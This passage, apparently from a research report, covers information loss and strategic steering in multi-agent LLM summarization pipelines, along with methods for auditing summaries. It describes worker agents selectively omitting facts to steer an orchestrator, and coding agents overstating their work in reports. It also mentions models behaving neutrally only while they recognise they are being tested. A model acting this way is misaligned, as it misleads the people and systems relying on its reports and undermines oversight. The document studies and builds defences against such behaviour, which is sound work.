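An accurate list of numbers can still be useless if it omits how they are connected. For example, "38 percent" and "eight months" are much less useful to the orchestrator if the summary doesn't say that both describe the same customer. When the output was a list, asking for relationships reduced the tax in all nine models on this set of problems.

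If only one stage can be re-grounded, meaning shown the problem again, the best choice is usually the stage after the handoff that loses the most information. Bu and colleagues tested this in a pipeline where that was the second handoff. In all seven models, re-grounding the stage after it worked better than re-grounding the stage before it. For Gemma 3 12B, re-grounding the later stage raised accuracy by 23.5 points, compared with 25 points for re-grounding every stage, while re-grounding the earlier stage lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

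The data processing inequality explains most of this. Any information the earlier stage extracts from the problem still has to pass through the lossy handoff, whereas the later stage gets the missing information directly. The inequality doesn't explain why the earlier repair made results slightly worse than no repair in all seven models on one of the two problem sets. In the pump case, the firm would gain more by letting the orchestrator open the 10-K than by having the worker read it again.

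The tax may be larger or smaller in other settings. The models were open, with 1 to 24 billion parameters, and both problem sets were mathematical, so one missing relationship could ruin an answer. The tax was smaller on the only other kind of task that the researchers could measure cleanly. A more ambitious rule for predicting which stage would lose the most failed its test, so developers still have to measure each stage of their own pipelines.

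It is also unclear how often an agent should return to the source. In *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026) recommend doing so about every nine steps, based on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They also report that total error grows linearly rather than exponentially. This partly follows from how they measure error. They add up one score per step and cap each score at 1, so the total can't grow faster than the number of steps. A serious error at the second step could still ruin a decision before the agent returns to the source at the ninth.

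A good summary can reduce the reading needed for re-grounding by showing the next agent where to look. Ao and colleagues give the example of a service center that may need outside providers. A specialist agent with room for one yes-or-no answer can report whether a particular provider is available or whether *any* provider is. The first answer may settle the matter, while the second shows whether the record is worth opening. In a simulation with 128 tasks, a planned mix of the two reports required 24.1 further readings on average, compared with 32.0 or 34.6 when every specialist gave the same kind of report. The pump worker could likewise use a few of its 300 words to say which note in the 10-K describes the customer's contract.

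## Steering on purpose

In most of the tests described so far, the summarizer had no reason to prefer one decision over another, but some summarizers do. A developer might tell a worker to promote certain shares, a client might want a summary that supports its case, or training might reward an agent for making its work look finished. Since the 1980s, economists have studied such situations with models in which an informed *sender* tries to influence a *receiver* who makes the decision. These models show how much a sender can gain even when the receiver knows its motive.

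### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants to win every case and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must report the result honestly. The judge knows how the investigation works.

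Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30 percent of cases. The prosecutor does best with an imprecise one, which returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three out of seven innocent ones. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Result: "guilty" | Result: "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
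| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

Half of the 60 defendants with a "guilty" result really are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants while knowing that only 30 percent are guilty.

The judge makes no error of reasoning. A rational reader's beliefs after a report must average out to the belief held before it, and here they do:

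0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3

The same rule limits the prosecutor. If the judge convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least t, and t is above 0.3, then

share convicted ≤ 0.3 / t

With t at 0.5, the limit is 60 percent. With t at 0.75, it is 40 percent.

The investigation doesn't increase the number of correct verdicts. Acquitting everyone would give the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation, the judge correctly convicts 30 defendants and correctly acquits 40, which is also 70.

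A worker could do the same to the orchestrator. Suppose 30 percent of the companies are good investments, and the orchestrator invests when a company is at least as likely to be good as bad. The worker could write a favorable summary of every good company and of three of every seven bad ones, leaving out problems such as the expiring contract. The firm would then invest in 60 percent of the companies.

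The gain depends on the decision being all or nothing. If the firm bought shares in proportion to its confidence in each company, an orchestrator that knew the worker's rule would buy the same amount on average whatever the rule was, because larger purchases after favorable summaries would exactly offset smaller ones after unfavorable summaries.

### Keeping to a known rule

The 60 percent figure also depends on *commitment*. The prosecutor has to choose the method before seeing the result, then report whatever the method returns. A prosecutor who could change the result would report "guilty" every time, so the judge would learn nothing from the report and acquit everyone.

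Kamenica and Gentzkow give several real cases where commitment is plausible. American law requires prosecutors to disclose important evidence that favors the accused. Schools choose a grading policy before they grade, and medical researchers register the design of a trial before enrolling patients.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the same outcomes are possible even if the sender doesn't promise to report everything. The sender can see the result privately and hide facts, as long as it openly chooses what to investigate and can't falsify what it reports. In a 2019 review, Kamenica doubts that this result matters much, because most real institutions are closer to full commitment. It may matter more for AI agents, because a worker's log shows which files it opened, and the orchestrator can often check a fact but can't easily see what the worker left out.

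Commitment can also be partial. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* describes a central bank that sometimes follows its official reporting rule and sometimes releases whatever message the country's leader prefers. The public can't tell which has happened. Suppose the prosecutor likewise follows the announced method with probability x and otherwise reports "guilty" regardless of the evidence.

The judge will convict after a "guilty" report only if at most three in seven innocent defendants receive one. Interference alone causes a fraction 1 − x of innocent defendants to be reported guilty, so x must be at least 4/7, or about 57 percent. Above that level, the prosecutor can make the official method stricter to offset the interference and still win 60 percent of cases. Below it, the judge stops believing the reports and the conviction rate drops to zero. A small drop in a sender's reliability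 can therefore end its influence over a rational receiver.

### Facts that a reader can check

In other models, the sender makes no commitment but can't lie, because the receiver can check its statements. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller who knows how many apples are in a closed box that holds up to 100. The seller may label the box "at least six apples" only if this is true.

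A sensible buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven could have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a box with no label is probably empty. Since buyers assume the lowest number that fits the label, the seller's best choice is to state the true number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal data about a product but cannot misreport it. If communication is free and the buyer can detect when data is missing, the buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and the salesman reveals everything. In another version of the model, the salesman reports the most favorable data and withholds the rest, much like the summarizer that listed three favorable findings out of twelve.

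According to lecture slides from Duke University (2025), full disclosure requires that the sender always have the information, that the receiver know this, and that disclosure cost nothing. These conditions often don't hold when a worker agent condenses a 10-K.

The first problem is that the worker may not have found the information. Suppose half of all companies depend heavily on one customer. A worker that wants the firm to invest writes "no major customer" when that is true and otherwise doesn't mention customers. If it always finds the information, its silence means there is a major customer. If it misses the information half the time, silence raises the probability only from 50 to 67 percent, because some silent workers would have written "no major customer" if they had found the information. If it misses the information nine times out of ten, the probability rises only to 53 percent.

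The second problem is the word limit. Including one fact in a 300-word summary means leaving out another. Even an honest worker omits nearly everything in the filing, so an orchestrator that assumed the worst about every omission would reject every company.

### Words that a reader can't check

*Cheap talk* is communication in which the sender can say anything without penalty and the receiver can't verify it. Crawford and Sobel introduced the standard model in 1982. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, "babbling", in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them, is always a possible outcome. It is the only outcome if the sender wants the same action whatever the facts are. When the two sides' interests partly agree, messages can be informative.

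A version of the Crawford and Sobel model shows how much information can reach the orchestrator. Suppose the right amount to invest in a company is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The orchestrator wants to invest exactly that amount, and the worker always wants 0.1 more. The worker can't credibly report the exact number, because if the orchestrator believed its reports, the worker would add 0.1. But it can credibly report "low" when the right amount is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above.

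The orchestrator invests 0.15, the middle of that range, when the worker says "low", and 0.65 when it says "high". If the right amount is 0.2, the worker would like 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it honestly says "low". If the right amount is exactly 0.3, it would like 0.4 and is indifferent between the two words. With this much disagreement, no finer scale would be credible. If the worker wanted at least 0.25 more than the right amount, even "low" and "high" would carry no information. Vague language such as "moderate risk" may therefore be the most precise report an orchestrator can rely on from a worker with an interest in the outcome.

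The three models and a fourth, trusting judge give very different results for the same prosecutor and defendants:

| What the judge relies on | Defendants convicted |
|---|---|
| A known method that the prosecutor keeps to | 60% |
| Checkable facts from a prosecutor known to have them | 30% |
| Statements that nobody can check | 0% |
| Every statement, taken at face value | 100% |

In a pipeline, a message may also pass through other agents with aims of their own. Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013) study such a chain in *Hierarchical cheap talk*. They first prove that when nobody randomizes, so each agent always sends the same message in the same situation, intermediaries can't improve the flow of information and their order doesn't matter. If the sector agent favors investing, moving it closer to the orchestrator or further away would then make no difference.

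None of these results holds when agents randomize. An intermediary can then improve communication, because its unpredictability can change what the first agent is willing to say, so there may be more information to pass on. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits only what a later agent can learn from a given message.

A demanding intermediary can also limit a sender that commits to a rule. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion*, the sender has to persuade each agent in the chain, and one of its best strategies is to target the agent that is hardest to persuade. If the sector agent forwarded only companies with at least a 75 percent chance of being good, the worker could get investments in at most 40 percent of companies, even though the orchestrator required only a 50 percent chance.

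### How far the assumptions hold for AI agents

A worker's rule is usually hidden from the orchestrator. The orchestrator may have written the task, but it doesn't have access to the developer's prompt, and a tendency acquired in training may not be documented anywhere. The worker still has something like a rule, because the same model with the same prompt tends to treat similar documents alike. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* that a sender and receiver who interact for a long time learn each other's strategies, and that this works much like commitment. An orchestrator has no such history with a worker that starts fresh each time. A developer can build that history by running the worker on many filings and comparing each summary with its filing.

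Orchestrators can often check a worker's summary but rarely do. An orchestrator that has the 10-K could check the worker's figures as easily as Grossman's buyer could count apples. But if it never reopens the filing, like the agents Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, the summary is much closer to cheap talk.

There is little evidence that models treat an omission as a warning. In the Lockheed Martin case, the receiver became more optimistic when a summary left out a warning, though that is only one example.

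Many AI receivers probably resemble the trusting judge more than the rational one. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no form of communication gives a sender more than commitment does, but their proof assumes that the receiver reasons correctly about the sender's strategy. A trusting orchestrator doesn't, so 60 percent isn't an upper limit for it.

### Models that learn to persuade

The economic models also assume that the sender is good at choosing what to reveal. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) tests whether language models have this skill. It takes claims from collections of human debates and has one model try to move another toward a target opinion on a seven-point scale. The senders included DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the receiver was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model.

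The stronger senders moved the receiver considerably further, and they adapted what they revealed as the conversation went on. Cheng and You then trained a 3-billion-parameter sender by rewarding it when the receiver moved toward the target. It became about as persuasive as much larger models, and its skill carried over to other receivers.

The reward depended only on the receiver's final opinion, whether or not it was correct. A developer could create the same incentive by accident, such as by rewarding a summarizer whenever the next agent approves its work. But the senders in this study argued about a claim and had no long document to condense. The results show that training can teach a model to influence a receiver, but the study didn't test how much influence a model could have by selecting true facts from a 10-K.

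Li and colleagues show that a sender's strategy can improve without retraining. They had models play a professor writing recommendation letters to an employer, a prosecutor addressing a judge, and police deciding what to reveal about their patrols. A search procedure repeatedly changed the instructions to both sides, including how much detail the letter gave about a student. In the simpler games, its results matched the theory. The receiver in these games was told the sender's strategy, so the games are closer to the prosecutor example than most pipelines are.

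Someone outside the pipeline may also have an aim, and content that a summarizer reads from outside can influence what its summary drops.

### Summaries written for one side

A summarizer may take a side because its prompt gives it a role. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarize 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half in criminal law and half in private law. The models summarized each decision four times, once from a plain request and three times in a legal role.

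The prompt for judges required impartiality, and the one for prosecutors told the model to consider evidence for and against the defendant. The prompt for defense attorneys asked for arguments that supported the client and answers to likely objections, with no instruction to be impartial or consider both sides.

Summaries written in an attorney's role included fewer of the decision's facts than those written as a judge or with no role, even though they were longer. In criminal cases, o1's summaries averaged 670 words when it wrote as a defense attorney and 337 when it had no role. Some of the extra text was presumably argument.

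Two other models labeled the facts and legal reasoning in each decision as favorable or unfavorable to the defense. The slant score is the share of favorable items that the summary included minus the share of unfavorable items it included. The table gives the criminal-law results in percentage points, with one figure from each labeling model.

| Role in the prompt | Facts | Court's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
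| None | +4.7 / +4.8 | −4.4 / −6.1 |
| Judge | +2.6 / +3.0 | −7.1 / −9.7 |
| Prosecutor | +0.1 / +1.9 | −9.3 / −10.5 |
| Defense attorney | +1.2 / +4.1 | −2.5 / −3.6 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that summaries favored the assigned side even when the prompt asked for balance. The figures for reasoning fit this conclusion best. Prosecutors' summaries leaned about 7 points further against the defense than defense attorneys' summaries did, but only 1 to 2 points further than judges' summaries, so the prosecutor role added little beyond what an impartial role produced. The differences in facts are smaller than the variation between measurement methods, and summaries written with no assigned role favored the defense more than the defense attorneys' summaries did.

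People saw a much clearer slant. Three annotators with Swiss legal training read summaries of ten cases, five of them criminal. They judged all of o1's defense summaries favorable to the defense, compared with fewer than 20 percent of its prosecutor summaries. Five cases are very few, and the annotators agreed only moderately. Still, the difference between their judgments and the fact counts makes sense if most of the slant lies in how a summary arranges and argues its material, because counting included facts would miss this emphasis framing.

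A one-sided text may be what a defense lawyer wants, but another agent could later receive it without the prompt that explains its slant. Cho and colleagues also warn that models may infer a user's role from earlier conversations and tailor summaries without being told to, but they didn't test this.

### Work reports that overstate success

An agent that reports on its own work has a conflict of interest if its training rewards apparent success. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, which describes the agent that uploaded its work to the wrong branch, examines 339 claims that agents admitted were false or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69.3 percent overstated what the work had achieved.

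In one case, a user reported that tables were missing from a database. The agent added code to create them and wrote that this "ensures tables exist", but when the user restarted the server, the same errors appeared. The new code discarded every instruction for creating a table because each began with a comment.

Most of the overstated claims had some real work behind them. In the largest group, 110 claims, the agent said a job was complete when a required part was missing. In another 71, it promised behavior that failed under some condition it had said was covered. In 56, it treated an intermediate result, such as a successful test of one component, as proof that the whole system worked.

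The 69.3 percent figure doesn't show how often agents overstate success rather than understate it, because users are likely to notice when a "finished" feature fails and have less reason to object when an agent understates what it did. In a separate random sample of 435 reports, which didn't depend on complaints, 37.2 percent contained at least one unfaithful claim.

Neither figure shows that the agents meant to mislead anyone. An agent may carelessly mistake a passed test for a working product. But its training could also favor such mistakes. Automated graders sometimes reward confident closing language, so an agent may score higher for claiming success than for accurately describing an unfinished job. This would consistently slant its reports in its own favor, whether or not it has anything like an intention.

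### Telling purpose from accident

You can't tell from a single summary why a worker left something out. A worker that omits the expiring contract may be trying to get the firm to invest, but it may also have missed the notes, run out of space or habitually favored material near the front. Any of these could produce the same 300 words.

Asking another model to look for hidden influence works poorly. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested this with 4,000 responses, half of which contained one of ten kinds of hidden influence, such as concealed advertising or an invented consensus. GPT-5.4 missed 18 percent of the cases when it was told which kind to look for. When it was asked only whether a response contained any hidden influence, it missed 27 percent and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the harmless responses.

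Other judges made different errors. When not told the kind of influence, o3 missed 52 percent of the cases, while Claude Opus 4 missed 2 percent but flagged 66 percent of the harmless responses. Giving the judges all ten definitions at once helped, but less than naming the right one.

False alarms are a serious problem when steering is rare. If 10 summaries in 1,000 were steered, a judge with GPT-5.4's error rates would catch about 7 of them and flag 99 harmless ones, so only about 7 percent of its alarms would be correct. The influence in this test was deliberately obvious, and a subtle slant would probably be harder to detect. But an auditor can compare summaries with their source, which these judges couldn't do.

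Access to records makes it much easier to check whether a claim is true. In the study of coding agents, a detector built on GPT-6 Astra compared each report with the full record of the work. It caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. But it doesn't establish why an agent made a false claim, and it wouldn't catch a one-sided selection of true facts.

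A better way to test for purpose is to keep the source the same and reverse who benefits. A developer could give the worker the pump maker's 10-K many times, telling it in half the runs that its client gains if the firm invests and in the other half that its client gains if the firm declines. The orchestrator then judges every summary. Let p be the share of runs in which it decides to invest:

effect of interest = p(client gains from investing) − p(client gains from declining)

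default slant = average of those two shares − p(full filing)

The table shows two invented results. In both, the orchestrator would invest half the time after reading the full filing.

| Worker | Client gains from investing | Client gains from declining | Default slant | Effect of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favors good news | 70% invest | 68% invest | +19 points | 2 points |
| Favors its client | 70% invest | 30% invest | 0 points | 40 points |

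The two workers would look identical in the first set of runs alone. Reversing the client's interest shows whether a worker slants the same way out of habit or changes its slant to follow the client.

Cho and colleagues' private-law cases come close to this test because the attorneys for the two sides received nearly the same prompt. Switching from the respondent's attorney to the plaintiff's had only a weak effect on the measured slant. It made the selection of facts 1.6 to 2.5 points more favorable to the plaintiff. The selection of legal reasoning moved slightly toward the plaintiff according to one labeling model and away according to the other.

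The same method could test work reports. An agent could summarize the same record of a coding task twice, once told that the work was its own and once told that it was another agent's. If it described the work as finished only when told the work was its own, carelessness would be an unlikely explanation.

A positive result still wouldn't prove that the model has a secret aim. If the prompt mentions a client, the model may reasonably take this as a request to support them. A negative result is also inconclusive, since the tester has to guess which interest matters. A worker trained to promote one manufacturer might ignore the client, and the slant would appear only if the tester switched the companies' names. A model that recognized the test could also behave neutrally until it was over.

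The prosecutor example suggests another test, changing how much confidence the orchestrator requires and telling the worker. If 30 percent of companies are good and the orchestrator requires a 50 percent chance that a company is good, a worker that wants as many investments as possible would do best to recommend every good company and three out of seven bad ones. If the orchestrator requires 75 percent, the worker should recommend only one out of seven bad companies, because any more would make its recommendations too unreliable to act on. A worker that just favors good news would have no reason to change its summaries when the requirement changes.

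## How to audit and limit a summarizer's influence

The usual test of a summary is a faithfulness check, in which a program splits the summary into claims and looks for support for each one in the source. This catches fabrications but not omissions, because omitted information leaves no claim to check.

Omissions may also be more common than unsupported statements. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which clinicians read 147 AI-generated summaries of patients' charts and flagged 46 omissions and 5 statements that the charts didn't support. A perfect faithfulness check would have caught the unsupported statements but missed the omissions.

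An auditor looking for omissions has to start from the source, decide which facts matter, and check whether the summary includes them. Two tools published in November 2026 can help. COVERAGE-TRACE tests whether a summary contains a fact the auditor has already chosen, and OmitEHR also helps choose the facts.

### Changing a fact in the source

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, test whether a summary depends on a particular fact. In the pump case, an auditor would do this:

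1. Choose a fact in the filing, such as the large customer's contract ending in eight months.
2. Make a copy of the filing in which only that fact is different, so that the contract ends in three years.
3. Give a language model the original filing and calculate how likely it would be to write the worker's exact summary. Do the same with the altered copy.
4. Compare the results. A summary that mentions the eight months should be less likely given the altered filing. If the summary leaves out the contract, its likelihood should barely change.

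The calculation is

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

S is the summary, X is the original source and X′ is the altered copy. The function ℓ is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens, so long summaries don't score worse just for being long. A small Δ suggests an omission. The researchers averaged Δ over up to three alterations, because a single odd replacement can mislead.

They tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair contained the chosen fact and the other didn't, sometimes because a vaguer phrase replaced it, such as "a large share" for "nearly three quarters". The score is the chance that the method rates a random summary with the omission as more suspicious than a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The method scored between 0.764 and 0.825 when run on four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The best alternative, which only compared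 the summary with the wording of the fact, scored 0.640.

The method responds specifically to the chosen fact, since its score fell to between 0.533 and 0.553 when the researchers used alterations meant for other examples. But it also responds to wording. In one case, changing "simple" to "complex" in the source led the method to rank the two summaries correctly, while changing it to "straightforward", a near-synonym, reversed the ranking. After the researchers subtracted the effect of such paraphrases, the scores dropped to between 0.591 and 0.624, no better than the rival's.

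It also performed worse on the kinds of content that auditors most need it to check. With one alteration per fact, it scored 0.888 on quantities but 0.766 on qualifications, which plain summaries of company reports tend to lose, and 0.719 on the reasons for decisions. Each of these groups contained only 20 to 24 pairs. Twelve of the 80 pairs had construction errors, but excluding them changed the results little. The models also received at most 3,500 characters of each source, or a page or two, so the test provides no evidence about performance on a 150-page filing.

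COVERAGE-TRACE needs only the text of the summary and a model that reveals its probabilities, so an auditor can use an open model to check a summary that a closed model wrote. But someone has to name the fact to check, so the method won't draw attention to the contract if nobody suspects that it matters.

### Learning what people usually include

Lin and colleagues base their measure of importance on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use. They collected notes from 5,000 hospital stays, totaling 2.9 million sentences, and used GPT-5-mini to label whether the clinician's summary of the stay reflected each sentence. They then trained a much smaller model to predict these labels from the sentence, its position and the rest of the record.

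When a new AI-written summary arrives, an auditing tool uses a small model to rank every sentence in the patient's notes and keeps the top 100. A large language model then checks whether the summary covers each of them. The tool lists the sentences that the summary doesn't cover as possible omissions.

Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 summaries without knowing which method had produced the candidates. In the alternative method, GPT-5-mini scored the importance of every sentence.

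| Out of 250 candidates | OmitEHR | Language model scores importance |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 | 83 |
| Confirmed by both clinicians | 71 | 17 |

OmitEHR took under 20 seconds per summary and cost between 3 and 13 cents, about a sixth of the alternative's cost. The expensive model checks 100 sentences regardless of the record's length.

These figures measure how many of the tool's warnings were right, not how many omissions it missed. Counting the missed omissions would have meant reading about 580 sentences per stay. The limit of 100 must cause some misses, because the clinicians' summaries in the test records reflected about 220 sentences per stay, by GPT-5-mini's count. That count is rough, since GPT-5-mini agreed with clinicians less often than they agreed with each other. All the records came from one medical center. The reviewers saw no decoys, such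 as facts the summary had covered, so it isn't clear how readily they would have confirmed anything the tool offered.

An investment firm could train a similar tool on its analysts' old memos. If the analysts had usually mentioned dependence on one customer, the tool would probably flag the missing 38 percent. It would be much less likely to flag a danger that no analyst had ever written about.

### Measuring how much information survives

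A developer comparing summarizers might prefer a measure that doesn't require a list of important facts. He and colleagues estimate the mutual information between documents and their summaries. They take N documents, generate M summaries of each, and calculate

Î(X; Z) = (1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ [ log p(zᵢⱼ | xᵢ) − log( (1/N) Σₗ p(zᵢⱼ | xₗ) ) ]

The summary zᵢⱼ is the jth summary of document xᵢ. The first term in the brackets is the summary's log-probability given its own document, and the second, which is subtracted, is the logarithm of its average probability over all N documents. The difference is large when the summary fits its own document much better than the others. In the tests, the summarizer also had a question to answer, so every probability was conditional on that question.

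Dividing the result by the summary's length gives the information per token. By this measure, a Qwen-2.5 summarizer with 7 billion parameters conveyed 5.5 times as much information per token as one with 1.5 billion. On a collection of web pages, a second model predicted text better when the summaries it received contained more information, with a correlation of −0.84 between estimated information and prediction error.

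The estimate relies on probabilities calculated by a language model. Models with 1 to 3 billion parameters can give high probabilities to nonsense, so He and colleagues mostly used a larger model from another family. A more serious weakness is that the estimate can never exceed log N, where N is the number of filings. With 100 filings, the maximum is about 6.6 bits, just enough to identify one filing out of 100, so a summary that contained only the company's name could reach it.

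The measure also does not detect slant. Suppose the pump maker is the only one of the 100 companies that reported a 14 percent rise in revenue, and the only one with a customer that provides 38 percent of its revenue and has eight months left on its contract. One summary reports only the growth, and another only the contract. Either fact identifies the filing, so both summaries can score close to 6.6 bits, but the orchestrator would probably invest after reading the first and decline after reading the second.

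The reconstruction test that Zhang and colleagues used to train their small summarizer has the same gap. It hides random blocks of the history and weights them equally, so a page of boilerplate counts as much as the page about the contract. Measures like this can show that a summarizer loses too much, but not that it is unbiased.

### Auditing the decision itself

The most direct test of influence is to compare what the receiver decides from the summary with what it decides from the source, as in the flip experiment on company reports. A firm can run this *decision audit* on its own pipeline:

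1. Draw a random sample of the documents the pipeline normally handles. Keep the same models, prompts and length limit as in everyday use.
2. Have fresh copies of the orchestrator read each full document several times, and record the usual decision.
3. Repeat the readings of the full document to find the rereading floor.
4. Have fresh copies decide from the worker's summary, with the same number of readings.
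5. Count the changed decisions and subtract the floor.
6. Count how many changes went in each direction.

The following numbers are invented. A firm audits 200 filings, and its orchestrator can answer "invest", "wait", "decline" or "can't tell". The summary changes the decision in 63 cases, or 31.5 percent. The 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.315 × 0.685 / 200) ≈ 0.064

or about 6 percentage points either way. If rereading the full filing changes 14 decisions, the floor is 7 percent, and the summaries account for roughly 24.5 points.

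The floor has a margin of error too. To estimate the margin of error for the difference, the firm can draw new samples of 200 from its 200 filings, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the difference each time. Lee and colleagues did this 5,000 times for their flip rates. Halving the margin would require four times as many filings.

The firm also needs to test separately whether the changes favor one direction. In the example, three of the changes are to or from "can't tell", so they don't count in either direction. Of the other 60, 40 are toward investing and 20 are toward declining. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would turn up in only about 1 percent of audits, so the firm would have good reason to suspect a tilt toward investing. This calculation is called a sign test, and its result is usually written p ≈ 0.01.

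If the split had been 30 to 30, the summaries would have changed just as many decisions but shown no tilt. A summarizer that causes many changes in both directions may need more space or a better prompt, while a consistent tilt is a reason to correct or replace it.

A summarizer can change the orchestrator's decisions more often in one direction than the other without being slanted. If the orchestrator would invest in 80 percent of the companies after reading the full filings, most changes will be away from investing, even if the summaries only add noise. Running a second summarizer on the same filings gives a fairer comparison, because both are measured against the same set of decisions.

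A steady slant can also flip very few decisions. Suppose each summary raises the orchestrator's probability of investing from 0.60 to 0.65, and no decision changes. The same slant could flip many decisions if the threshold for investing were raised later. The audit should therefore record the average change in probability, with its sign, as well as the number of flips.

Rare failures are harder to find by sampling. If one summary in 500 leaves out something disastrous, a sample of 200 has about a two-in-three chance of containing no such case. The firm can add test filings with a decisive fact planted in the notes and count how often the fact reaches the orchestrator. It should report the results of these tests separately, because the test filings don't represent its normal work.

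### An agent that checks disagreements

An audit can also happen before the receiver sees anything. Lee and colleagues built an agent that chooses between two summaries of the same document, one by GPT-5.4 mini and one by DeepSeek V4 Flash. Both models used the prompt that asks for caveats and comparisons.

The agent looks for points on which the summaries differ, searches the source for the relevant terms and reads a short passage around each match, rather than reading the document from start to finish. It has to make at least four such checks. It labels each claim as supported, unclear or overclaiming, and each important passage as covered, partly covered or missed. It then picks the summary with less overclaiming, and uses coverage to settle close cases. In the Lockheed Martin case, it chose DeepSeek's summary, which had kept the warning.

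The agent has to select one summary without editing it. In early trials, Lee and colleagues let the agent edit the text, but its edits tended to break the context the summary had preserved and made decisions less faithful to the source.

With the selected summaries, the flip rate was 19.5 percent for quarterly reports and 19.9 percent for earnings calls. Plain summaries had flipped 31.5 and 24.9 percent, but most of the improvement on the reports came from the better prompt, which had already brought the rate down to 21.2 percent. To isolate the value of checking, the researchers compared the agent's choice with a random choice between the same two summaries, using only Gemini as the receiver:

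| How the summary was chosen | Flips, quarterly reports | Flips, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.3% | 22.2% |
| By the auditing agent | 20.3% | 18.5% |
| Always DeepSeek's | 20.3% | 22.6% |

The 2.0-point gain on the reports could easily be chance, and always using DeepSeek's summary did equally well. The 3.7-point gain on the calls is probably real, though small. Processing all the calls cost $7.52 with the agent and $3.82 with the better prompt alone. Processing the reports cost $9.07 and $8.06, respectively.

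The design partly explains why the gain is small. The agent investigates only where the summaries disagree, so if both leave out the expiring contract, nothing prompts it to search for the customer. It can also only choose between the summaries, so it can't fix a fault they share.

### Design measures, from cheap to expensive

An audit shows how much influence a summarizer has. Other measures give the receiver a better chance of noticing a problem in everyday use.

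| Measure | Added cost | What it can expose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links from claims to source passages | A few tokens per claim, plus any passages the receiver opens | Unsupported claims and lost context | No link leads to a fact the summary omits |
| Required field for dissent and uncertainty | A few dozen words | Caveats and opposing evidence | The worker may fill it with stock phrases |
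| Second summarizer | Another full reading, possibly by a cheap model | Points on which the summaries differ | Omissions that both share |
| Spot checks of originals | A full reading by the receiver or a person for each case | Any omission in the cases checked | No protection for the other cases |

Links are useful only if the linked passage supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked the citations in research reports by 14 models. Among the leading models, at least 94 percent of links worked and over 80 percent led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim in only 39 to 77 percent of cases. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4.

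The true rates may be somewhat better. The researchers' program assumed that a citation at the end of a passage applied to all the uncited sentences before it, but the citation may not have been meant to cover some of the sentences counted as "unsupported." Still, a receiver shouldn't treat a working link as proof that the source supports the claim. A link to a specific passage in the 10-K is much easier to check than a link to the whole filing.

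A *required field* can make the worker state a checkable claim where it might otherwise omit evidence. If it has to answer "What is the strongest evidence against this conclusion?", it must report the customer's contract, name something weaker or write that it found nothing. The orchestrator can check any of these answers against the filing, and an ordinary faithfulness check can catch a false "no major customer". Another useful field would state how many findings the worker read and how it chose the ones it reported, which the reader in the twelve-findings example needed to know.

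None of the studies described here tested such a field alone. The closest evidence comes from the prompt that asked for caveats, which reduced flips on quarterly reports by about a third but also changed other instructions. A fixed field can also encourage a worker to invent balance that the source doesn't have, so the worker should be allowed to answer that the evidence points one way.

A second summarizer helps most when its mistakes differ from those of the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or have the same base architecture, so a firm should choose a second model that differs in both. The study also finds more shared errors among accurate models, so replacing two weak summarizers with two strong ones could leave fewer disagreements to investigate.

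*Spot checks* cost the most per case, but a firm can choose how many to make. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 summaries contain a serious omission and the firm has someone read 50 originals chosen at random. The chance of finding none of the omissions is about half a percent, so the firm will almost certainly learn that it has a problem, but it will catch only about five of the 100 bad summaries. To protect the decisions that matter most, the firm could check every large investment and use random checks to estimate how often summaries of the rest contain serious omissions.

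These measures apply to facts from the source. A user's standing instructions need separate protection, through pinning or constraint extraction. In a longer chain, re-grounding can give a later agent the source itself.

### Reporting what a summary removed

In *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, Spitale and Germani (2026) want AI literature tools to report how much information a summary removed and how easily a reader can recover it. The title refers to Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a computer gives 42 as the answer to everything, but nobody remembers the question. A summary can be just as hard to use without its question and conditions.

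They describe the value of a summary of length L as

V(L) = R(L) × U(L) / C(L)

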